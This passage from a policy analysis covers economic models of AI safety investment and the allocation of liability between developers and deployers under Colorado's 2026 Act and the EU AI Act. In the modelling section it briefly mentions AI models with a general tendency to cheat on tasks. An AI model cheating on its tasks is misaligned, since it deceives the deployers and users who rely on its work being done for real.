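In the game, the cost of safety rises with the square of the safety level, so a little safety is cheap and each further improvement costs more than the last. Revenue also rises with safety because customers value it. The game includes no victims or damages, so the companies' only reasons to invest in safety are revenue and regulation.

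If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each receives half of any extra revenue from improving safety. The specialist, which moves last, keeps improving safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. It reaches that point after adding 0.25, regardless of what the developer has done. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

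Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the companies achieve without any rule. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or withdraw. Supplying it costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the specialist stays in the market, with a profit of 0.0049. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. It therefore cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0, and final safety falls to 0.49.

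The developer could profit from this only because the floor guarantees that someone else will do the work. Without the floor, if the developer had contributed nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would have halved.

A loss of 0.01 is small, but a weaker floor can cause a larger one. With these numbers, floors below 0.375 have no effect, but above that level contributing nothing becomes profitable for the developer. A floor of 0.38 therefore reduces final safety to 0.38, about a quarter below the unregulated level.

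The next table compares several rules with the revenue split held equal. Laufer and colleagues work through the cases with no floor and with floors on both companies, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
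| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict safety floor on the specialist alone raises safety to 1.00, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit. With a floor of 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the specialist, each adds 0.50, and both earn more than they did without regulation.

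The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise alone. Once the developer had contributed 0.50, the specialist could keep its word and earn 0.25, or stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125. Stopping early would leave the developer with only 0.125, so a developer that expected this would not contribute 0.50. The floors make the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

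Some weak floor on the specialist provably backfires for every division of revenue that gives both companies a share, and the problem is worse when the developer's share is large. The developer's effort does not collapse under every division, however. In the proof for the 0.49 floor, the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their joint payoff. Final safety is still 0.49, but the developer contributes 0.245 and takes about 88% of the revenue, while the specialist earns nothing.

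Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Safety floors again backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and were set just below the level of safety reached without regulation. Both companies tended to gain when the regulator divided the burden about equally between them.

### A market in which the same rule does no harm

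*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its game, one developer supplies a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose customer service chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear all the cost of such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation, and the developer bears none.

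The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, buys any additional safety training it wants, and finally decides how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects itself and n is the amount the developer provides. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data are less useful for the firm's particular task. The term with b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β determines how quickly training reduces it. The term a covers the remaining costs. More data always help, but each addition helps less than the one before.

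Under these assumptions, every firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. If the target is 100 and the developer's work is worth 30 to the firm, the firm adds 70. A rule requiring 90 changes nothing, because the firms already reach 100. A rule requiring 120 makes them do more, and Tsoy proves that the developer does not cut its investment in response. But if the requirement is too strict, firms may stop using the model.

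The developer may still invest too little. Its work benefits every deployer, but it is paid only through fees, and bargaining leaves the deployers with part of the gain. In the earlier example, retraining saves the deployers $500,000. A developer that captures half of this in higher fees gains $250,000 and retrains the model, while one that captures 30% gains $150,000 and does not. The threshold is again 40%, but here the developer's share depends on its bargaining power rather than its liability.

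If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the firms pay a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5 and the firms still add some safety of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. It collects even less if it charges by the token.

The competing firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. This may still not be too much for society, since joint profit leaves out any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for.

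Tsoy also considers a minimum standard for the developer. As long as the firms still add whatever safety the developer leaves out, requiring more of the developer does not make the final products safer, because the firms cut back by the same amount. The standard can still save money, since the developer does once what each firm would otherwise do separately. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, a minimum standard of 0.50 for the developer raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.75.

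### Which assumptions account for the disagreement

Tsoy says the backfiring occurs because Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly. Of these factors, competition between the downstream firms probably matters least. In Tsoy's game, competition changes the firms' safety target, but each firm does whatever work the developer has left to reach that target, regardless of what its rivals spend.

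The downstream company's response when the developer neglects safety matters more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum safety requirement for the specialist removes that penalty, because the specialist must then make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms would make up the shortfall even without a minimum, so a weak one gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

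It also matters when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they fix their shares before anyone invests, and the developer keeps its share however little it does. In Tsoy's game, the developer negotiates its fee after it has invested. If it has done less, the firms must spend more themselves, so they will pay less for the model. This would discourage the developer from cutting back even under Laufer and colleagues' cost formula, because a specialist that has to reach 0.49 would pay well for a model that was already safer.

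Neither assumption fits every AI product. Tsoy's account suits failures that deployers can make up for with filters or better instructions, but is much less suited to flaws that only retraining can remove. Tsoy's formula gives full weight to the deployer's own safety data and less to the developer's, which makes sense for errors about a travel agency's cancellation policy but not for a general tendency to cheat on tasks. A deployer that reaches the model only through an API may be unable to make up for such a tendency at any reasonable price.

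A large customer may negotiate its payment after testing a finished model, as in Tsoy's game. A small software firm usually accepts a published price, which doesn't depend on that firm's own safety costs, although the developer can set a new price with each release.

### Passing liability on through fees

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents too. Since the developer now wants the firm to take precautions, they bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee.

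If the law only moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fee to cover it. Suppose the law moves half of each deployer's $10,000 expected loss. Each deployer saves $5,000 but pays the developer $5,000 more, so neither gains or loses. Retraining would reduce the developer's liability, but it would also reduce the surcharge that covers it, so the developer has no more reason to retrain than before.

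This seriously challenges the simple 40% rule, which assumes that fees stay the same. If fees adjust fully, the developer will retrain as long as it can capture enough of the total saving, however the law divides a given loss between developer and deployer. If fees do not adjust, the legal division determines whether the developer retrains. Most real cases probably fall in between, and contract terms and insurance can shift the cost again.

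In Tsoy's model, additional liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages firms to invest in safety. But it also makes the business less profitable, so firms produce less and have less reason to invest. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the new liability firms can avoid through better training.

The level of investment depends on (1 − a − w) × b, where w is the cost of running the model. Liability that training can prevent adds to b, and liability that it can't prevent adds to a. If a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, the product is 0.01. Adding 0.02 of preventable liability raises the product to 0.02. But adding 0.3 of unpreventable liability and 0.005 of preventable liability lowers it from 0.01 to 0.005. Liability for accidents that nobody could have prevented may therefore reduce the effort to prevent other accidents.

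Competition between developers does not change these results much, according to another of Tsoy's appendices. A firm that can threaten to switch developers pays a lower fee, but neither side changes how much it invests in safety. If the firms use a model with public weights, total safety is generally lower, because no developer invests on behalf of all of them.

### What the models leave out and how to test them

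Tsoy's model covers frequent, modest accidents that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues represent all safety as a single number and assume that revenue rises with it at a constant rate, so their results have little bearing on a rare disaster. A catastrophe could cost more than everything the responsible company owns. In that case, the judgment-proof problem limits what liability can achieve, however the law divides it.

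Both models also assume that companies obey the rules. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can audit properly and impose large enough fines. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, a company must meet its floor or withdraw. If the developer contributed nothing because it relied on the specialist's floor, and the specialist ignored that floor, final safety would be only 0.25. Perfect enforcement is a strong assumption, given Colorado's small budget for its new Act. Neither game includes a victim who has to discover and prove the harm, so both leave out the chance of having to pay, which matters so much in the simple condition.

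Both papers are theoretical and don't test their predictions against market data. A useful test would be to see how downstream firms respond when a developer releases a model that cheats less, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5. If firms that moved to the newer model reduced their own checks by a similar amount, that would support Tsoy's assumption. If they kept the same checks, Laufer and colleagues' assumption would look more plausible.

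Researchers could test whether developers earn anything from safety by comparing what customers pay for models of similar ability but different safety records. They could also check whether customers agreed to the price before or after the developer finished its safety work. If customers pay no more for the safer models, it would be hard to argue that fees can replace liability.

To test directly for backfiring, researchers would need to track how developers behave when a new rule applies mainly to their customers. The EU's high-risk rules for employment tools, due to apply from 2 December 2027, offer a chance to do this. Researchers could test successive models for bias in ranking job applicants before and after that date, and compare the trend with that for hazards the rules do not cover. They would also need records of what system builders themselves spend on safety, because a finished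 tool could become safer even if the model's developer did less.

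## Colorado: from a duty of care on both parties to shares of fault

Colorado has passed two laws dividing responsibility for biased AI tools. The 2024 Act, which never took effect, would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination. Its replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, drops this duty. Instead, developers must supply information, deployers must notify the people affected, and a court that finds unlawful discrimination must divide the fault between developer and deployer.

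### The duty of care in the 2024 Act

Colorado's 2024 Act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition covered impact, a hiring tool could discriminate under the Act even if nobody had meant to exclude anyone.

The developer's duty of reasonable care covered only risks arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses", a limit that did not apply to the deployer's duty. The Act did not require anyone to retrain a biased model, but a developer that knew its model marked down older applicants and sold it for recruitment anyway would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

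Much of the Act concerned information. A developer had to give deployers, and other developers of the same system, a summary of the types of training data and describe the system's known and foreseeable limitations. It also had to describe how it had tested the system for discrimination and what it had done to reduce the risk. If its testing showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the developer had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

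Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each high-risk system every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. A rejected applicant had a right to know the principal reasons for the decision, to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

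Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. A company that had met the Act's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this. A company also had a defence if it found a violation itself, for example through adversarial testing, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework such as NIST's.

As enacted, the 2024 Act had no clause imposing joint and several liability, although some summaries describe it as doing so. It also ruled out private lawsuits for violations, so it gave victims no damages for companies to share. A rejected applicant would have had to sue under some other law, which would have determined who paid.

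### How joint liability ended the 2025 talks

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations. According to the National Law Review, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before its original effective date of 1 February 2026.

Legislators tried to do so in a special session in August 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, proposed a shorter law based mainly on disclosure, which would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. The sponsors wanted developers to be responsible for what they sold. A school or small employer cannot inspect a model, and without joint liability it might have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have found. Technology companies objected that they would be paying for customers' decisions that they could not control.

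The disagreement mattered most when one of the companies could not pay. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the laboratory has 10% of the fault. If the software firm and the employer are solvent, the laboratory ends up paying $10,000 under either rule. If both are bankrupt, it pays the full $100,000 under joint and several liability. That rule would therefore have cost laboratories most when they sold to small, poorly funded customers, which is also when a victim most needs someone else to collect from.

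The two sides did not reach a deal, and the legislature only postponed the 2024 Act to 30 June 2026. The governor's AI policy working group then prepared a replacement called the KILO draft. In *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, Boudjalis describes it as a move away from detailed governance requirements towards consumer notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping.

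The 2026 Act has the same main elements and adds rules for dividing fault. Rodriguez was again a prime sponsor. According to the official bill history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it 13 days after its introduction.

### Who counts as a developer under the 2026 Act

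The 2026 Act treats the software firm as a developer, and the laboratory too if it knowingly supplies its model for hiring tools. It also changes when modifying a system makes someone a developer. Under the 2024 Act, anyone who deliberately changed a system became a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under the 2026 Act, the change must materially alter the system's use. Suppose a consultant fine-tunes an employer's screening tool on past hiring decisions and teaches it to prefer younger applicants. The 2024 definition would have covered the consultant. Under the 2026 definition, the modification alone does not make the consultant a developer, because the tool is still used to screen applicants. The consultant could still be a developer if it sells or licenses the altered tool.

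By the same logic, the exception for earlier developers does not apply if the later company only makes the system more biased at the same job. In the consultant's case, the original supplier remains a developer and would have to persuade a court that someone else was at fault.

The Act also excludes some general chat tools that give consumers information, answer questions or generate other content. A tool is excluded only if it has an acceptable use policy that forbids using its output in consequential decisions, and if "a person" has not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions.

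Whether the Act applies could depend on who counts as "a person". Suppose a recruiter ignores the policy and asks a general chatbot to rank 50 CVs. If "a person" includes the recruiter's employer, the exclusion does not apply, because the employer intended to use the chatbot for a consequential decision, and the employer owes applicants the Act's notices. If the term means only the chatbot's supplier, the Act may not cover the chatbot, and the applicants may never learn that the employer used it. The first reading fits the words better and prevents an employer from escaping its duties by breaking its supplier's rules.

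On either reading, the laboratory is unlikely to have many duties or much liability. Its duty to provide documents depends on whether it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, and its liability for discrimination depends on a similar test.

### What companies must disclose and review

The 2026 Act keeps some of its predecessor's disclosure requirements but drops most of those that obliged companies to look for discrimination.

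| Subject | 2024 Act, repealed | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Limitations the developer must disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Developer's tests for discrimination | Describe them to deployers | No express requirement |
| Discrimination found after release | Report to the attorney general | No report required |
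| Deployer's impact assessment | At least once a year | None |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Section 1702 requires a developer to tell deployers the tool's intended uses, any known harmful or inappropriate uses, its known limitations and risks, and the categories of its training data, as far as the developer knows them. The developer must also explain how to use and monitor the tool and how to carry out human review. It must tell deployers about any material update within a reasonable time.

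Developers owe these documents only to deployers. The 2024 Act also required developers to supply information to other developers of the same system, but section 1702 of the 2026 Act does not. A laboratory can therefore be a developer under the 2026 Act without owing the software firm any documents, even though that firm is the customer most able to test the model and adapt the product.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool in hiring before it does so, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to obtain more information, including the names of the tool and its developer. This helps an applicant identify a second company to sue, although the named developer will usually be the software firm rather than the laboratory whose model the tool is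 built on.

A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not simply defer to the tool. This review may reverse a decision based on a biased score, but the model will score the next applicant in the same way. The Act does not require the employer to look for a pattern in the decisions it reverses or to report one to the software firm.

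Only the attorney general can enforce these requirements, and violations count as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the company first receives a notice and has 60 days to cure it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030. From January 2028 until then, the attorney general must publish annual counts of enforcement actions and cure periods, separately for developers and deployers.

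The Act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It makes allowances for some regulated sectors. For example, an insurer subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business, but not in its hiring.

### How section 1707 divides liability

Section 1707 covers lawsuits alleging discrimination under state law. Under its first subsection, a developer or a deployer "may be held liable" when a covered tool materially influenced the decision. The Act creates no new right to sue, so an applicant must bring a claim under an existing law such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

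This leaves some doubt about how far the first subsection extends liability. Discrimination laws mostly regulate employers, landlords and others who make decisions, and a software firm may be none of these. The new section could be read as making developers proper defendants in discrimination cases. It could also be read more narrowly, as only dividing the loss when the older law already applies to a developer, for instance by treating it as the employer's agent, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* argues under federal law. The narrower reading fits the statement about new rights to sue, but it could leave the section with little effect on developers.

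**Relative fault.** Subsection 2 requires the court to allocate fault "among deployers and developers" according to their relative fault. The Act does not define fault, which will make this difficult in cases about discriminatory impact. An employer can be liable for using a screening method that excludes older applicants without good reason, even if it did not intend to exclude them. The court will need to compare the companies on a basis other than intent, such as who knew about the pattern, who could have tested for it or who could have stopped it at the lowest cost. The Act leaves that choice to judges, though choosing the last would bring the law close to Hirschoff and Calabresi's test.

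It is also unclear what happens to the share of a laboratory that does not count as a developer. In the earlier example, the laboratory was 50% at fault, the software firm 30% and the employer 20%. If the court divides the fault only between the software firm and the employer, in the same proportions, they pay 60% and 40% of the $100,000. If it leaves half the fault with the absent laboratory, the applicant may collect only $50,000. The first approach compensates the applicant in full and makes the software firm pay for a flaw in its supplier's model. The firm then has a stronger reason to choose the model carefully, but the laboratory has no direct reason to fix the flaw.

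Subsection 3 prevents a defendant from using the new section to blame the applicant, so a court can reduce the award for the applicant's own conduct only if existing law already allows it.

Subsection 4 provides that the section does not create joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law". This settles the 2025 dispute largely in the technology companies' favour. Colorado's general rule for injury claims already makes each defendant liable only for its own share of fault, unless defendants knowingly pursue a common plan to do wrong. An ordinary sale of hiring software would not meet that exception. If the software firm is bankrupt, the applicant will probably be unable to recover the firm's share of the damages.

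Under subsection 5, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a manner the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and the tool materially influenced the decision. Because the list uses "or", any one of these is enough to meet the first condition. A software firm that advertises its tool to recruiters would therefore have difficulty avoiding liability by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms.

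The protection covers the manner of use as well as the purpose. If the software firm's instructions warn employers not to rely on scores for translated CVs, and an employer relies on them anyway, the firm can argue that this was not an intended use. Subsection 6 preserves the employer's liability for its own acts.

**Indemnities.** Subsection 7 voids a contract term that would make another company cover a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A software firm that sells a biased tool cannot require the employer to pay the firm's share of a judgment, and the employer cannot require the firm to pay for the employer's own fault. In the $100,000 example, the employer must pay its $20,000 itself or through insurance, which the Act expressly permits.

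Despite the ban, a developer can still enforce an indemnity if it complied with section 1702 and the deployer used the tool in an unintended way. This encourages accurate documentation, because a developer that withheld a known limitation could lose the indemnity. The ban refers to the acts or omissions of a "developer" or "deployer", so a laboratory at the start of the supply chain that falls outside the definition of a developer may still be able to make the software firm cover its legal costs and losses.

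Under subsection 9, a company cannot excuse a violation of another law by saying it used software to make the decision. Subsection 8 preserves any separate liability under state law. An applicant might therefore try to bring a product liability or consumer protection claim against a developer that subsection 5 protects. Courts will have to decide how far to allow such claims without undoing that protection.

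### Whether a developer has reason to correct a biased model

A software firm that knows its tool marks down older applicants can comply with section 1702 by disclosing the problem. The attorney general cannot penalise the firm under the Act for leaving the tool unchanged. Any pressure to correct the tool comes from discrimination lawsuits and from customers who want to avoid them.

The example from the previous section illustrates how strong that pressure might be. Retraining costs the laboratory $200,000 and avoids $500,000 of harm across 100 deployers. Suppose courts assign the laboratory half the fault if it is liable at all, and victims recover one-fifth of the losses they could claim. The next table shows the most the laboratory would spend to avoid this liability, assuming its fees stay the same.

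| Laboratory's position | Deployers in Colorado | Harm avoided there | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets the model for hiring | 100 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Markets the model for hiring | 2 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Does not offer it for hiring | 100 | $500,000 | $0 |

In the first row, liability would justify spending $40,000 on a better set of training examples, but not $200,000 on retraining. The second row is more realistic for a national product, since Colorado has slightly less than 2% of the US population. Discrimination law in other states adds to the financial pressure, but Colorado's rules for dividing fault can account for only a small part of the total. By contrast, many of the software firm's own remedies are cheap.

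The software firm therefore has the clearest reason to act. It cannot disclaim use in hiring without abandoning its business, and it may have to bear the fault of a laboratory that the Act does not cover. It should be willing to pay more for a model that treats older applicants fairly, which would give the laboratory an indirect reason to retrain. But like Shavell's restaurant customers, the firm must first be able to tell which model is fairer.

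The Act does little to help a deployer learn about a model's limitations, because the developer has to disclose only those it knows about. A developer that tests for age bias and finds some must tell its customers, and an applicant's lawyer may later use that disclosure against it, so the developer is better protected if it never tests and has nothing to disclose. The 2024 Act reduced this advantage by covering foreseeable limitations and requiring developers to describe their tests.

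The exception for component makers that lack actual knowledge also gives laboratories a reason not to read their customers' applications or examine API traffic, since either might reveal that a model is being used for hiring. The benefit of ignorance is limited, because a laboratory that learns of a use is liable for it under subsection 5 only if it also intended, marketed or otherwise chose that use. A laboratory that has never offered its model for hiring could therefore investigate a rejected applicant's complaint without taking on responsibility for the employer's decision.

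A laboratory gains most by disclaiming the use in advance. It can forbid the use of its model for consequential decisions in its acceptable use policy, avoid mentioning recruitment in its advertising and continue to sell API access to anyone. If it does little to enforce the policy, it may receive revenue from hiring tools while bearing none of the liability. The main drawback is commercial, because a software firm that builds its whole business on a model will want written permission for its intended use, and that permission would bring the laboratory back within the Act. Large customers can probably insist on written permission, but a small firm that accepts standard terms cannot.

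A software firm has less room for disclaimers. It could warn employers not to use its tool on CVs written in another language, since a recruiter can read those instead, but it could hardly sell a general hiring tool with instructions not to use it on anyone over 40. A warning may be the cheapest remedy for a narrow fault that the employer can work around. If a bias affects a large share of applicants, however, the employer's only safe response may be to stop buying the tool, and the threat of losing customers would do more than the warning to get the bias fixed.

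### The case for confining liability to chosen uses

There are good reasons not to make a developer liable for everything people do with its model. It has too many customers to test the model for every hiring, lending or rental decision they might use it for. An employer knows it is making a hiring decision and can choose a tool intended for that. If an employer uses a translation model to judge applicants' honesty, retraining the model is not a sensible way to prevent the harm.

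Broader liability could also reduce the supply of useful models. If a laboratory had to pay for misuse it could neither foresee nor prevent, it would raise prices for everyone or refuse to serve small customers it could not investigate. In Tsoy's model, liability for unpreventable accidents can also make firms invest less in preventing avoidable ones. A rule based on the uses a laboratory chooses lets it decide which markets to enter and test its model for those.

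These arguments are weaker for common, foreseeable uses. Scoring CVs is an obvious application of a language model, and if the model itself undervalues long careers, the developer can probably prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Legislators could have made developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses and left unusual ones to deployers. The 2024 Act did not go that far either. Its duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, although it required developers to describe the foreseeable ones.

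The limit in subsection 5 is therefore easiest to defend for unusual uses and later modifications, and hardest when a laboratory profits from a widespread use that its terms nominally forbid. A court could address the latter case by finding that a laboratory "intended" a use it knowingly served for years. The text leaves room for that argument, but a court might reject it.

### The unfinished rules

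The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on post-decision disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows him to adopt rules on its other provisions. His office proposed a first draft on 11 August, and its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page said a revised draft would follow by 23 September. The revised draft appeared on 6 October, less than three weeks before the public hearing.

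The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would partly close the gap between the laboratory and the software firm. It defines a "midstream developer" as a company that builds one covered tool into another and supplies the result to a deployer or another developer. One example in the draft is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models. If the customer configures the product further before using it, the midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on.

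This would give the software firm a reason to ask the laboratory about known biases, but the firm can pass on only what it receives. The draft does not oblige a laboratory outside the definition of a developer to write anything. It also wrongly cites section 1704, on deployers' disclosures, for the developer's documents, which come under section 1702. The final rules would need to correct the citation to make the duty clear.

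Other parts of the August draft would make the documents more useful. Developers would have to identify the kinds of decisions a tool is unsuitable for, and their instructions should cover monitoring methods, including the analysis of aggregate data where appropriate. Such instructions could lead an employer to compare scores by age before anyone complains. A developer could withhold trade secrets but would still have to convey the required information in another form. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the department also asked what developers should disclose about their testing. Requiring such disclosure would reduce the advantage of not looking for bias.

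The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the October draft in some detail in its objections, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). According to the Chamber, the draft presumes material influence if a decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

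Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is sound, but the employer is far better placed than the applicant to show how its recruiter reached the decision. Without a presumption, an employer could claim that almost any score was only one thing the recruiter saw. The rule may also affect developers, since subsection 5 makes them liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the attorney general's presumption in a private discrimination case.

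The October draft would also require employers to name the sources of the personal data used and would presume that they know which sources their vendors use. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with complicated supply chains and wants disclosure by category instead. The requirement would burden employers, especially small ones, but the presumption would give them a reason to demand the information from software firms, which otherwise have little reason to volunteer it.

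At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. The attorney general has kept the January date but told companies that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asks for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. The promise does lower a developer's chance of a penalty in the first months, particularly for careless omissions.

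### The xAI lawsuit and federal opposition

xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026, about a month before its repeal. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. That suspension probably does not protect anyone from the new Act, because the 2024 Act's duty of care no longer exists and the October draft rules kept 1 January 2027 as their effective date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still described that date as the deadline for compliance. A company that delayed its preparations because of the lawsuit would be taking a considerable risk.

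Federal opposition has also focused on the repealed law. In July 2026 the Trump administration published a proposal against state AI laws that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The 2026 Act does not use that term and relies on existing discrimination law. This may make it a less obvious target, but a broad federal override of state AI statutes could still displace it. If it did, a rejected applicant could probably still sue the employer under general discrimination law, but the special rules on developers' fault and indemnities could disappear.

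## The EU AI Act on high-risk systems: duties of providers and deployers

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require a software firm that sells a hiring tool in the European Union under its own name to look for risks such as bias, reduce them before sale, and correct or withdraw the tool if it turns out to break the rules. Unlike under Colorado's current Act, the firm will not be able to meet its duties merely by disclosing a known bias. The laboratory that trained the underlying model will have much narrower duties, mostly to help the software firm comply.

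Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed several rules on relations between companies. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose or a safety role in a regulated product. Annex III to the Act groups the sensitive purposes into eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The employment area includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the software firm's tool is high-risk.

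The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider specifies. The provider can specify that purpose in advertising as well as in instructions, so a firm that markets a tool to recruiters cannot avoid the high-risk rules just because its terms forbid using the tool for hiring. A laboratory that offers a model for any task has not given it a high-risk purpose, and the high-risk rules apply to systems, not to models alone. Most of the duties therefore fall on the software firm that markets the tool.

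The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as a program that only converts CVs into a common format. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, such as a tool that scores applicants. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that relies on it must record its reasoning and register the system. Cooley (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simplified version.

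AI in a regulated product, such as a gas boiler, is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU law requires an independent assessment of the product. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that only saves energy, which may fall outside the definition, with software that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. Software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, however the provider describes it. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

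### The provider's duties, from design to recall

The Act follows European product safety law, in which the manufacturer is responsible for the finished product, including parts it bought from others. The software firm chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what the tool is for, so it is well placed to test the whole tool before anyone uses it.

The firm must first set up risk management and continue it for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. This duty covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or the technical information it supplies. These include bias in a rented model if the firm can offset it, for instance by removing graduation dates from CVs or choosing another model. Any remaining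 risk must be acceptable, and the firm itself judges whether it is.

The duty to ensure data quality is harder to meet for a firm that did not train the model. The data used to develop a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must look for biases in them. A firm that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions can check those records but not the data on which the laboratory trained the original model. The Act is unclear about how far the duty extends to the laboratory's data. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers could describe such data, the checks they made and any gaps they found.

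Testing for bias may require sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends the permission to deployers and to developers of other systems and models, but does not require them to test. One condition is that no other party may have access to the data. An employer that finds a disparity between ethnic groups can therefore report the result to the software firm but cannot send it the underlying records.

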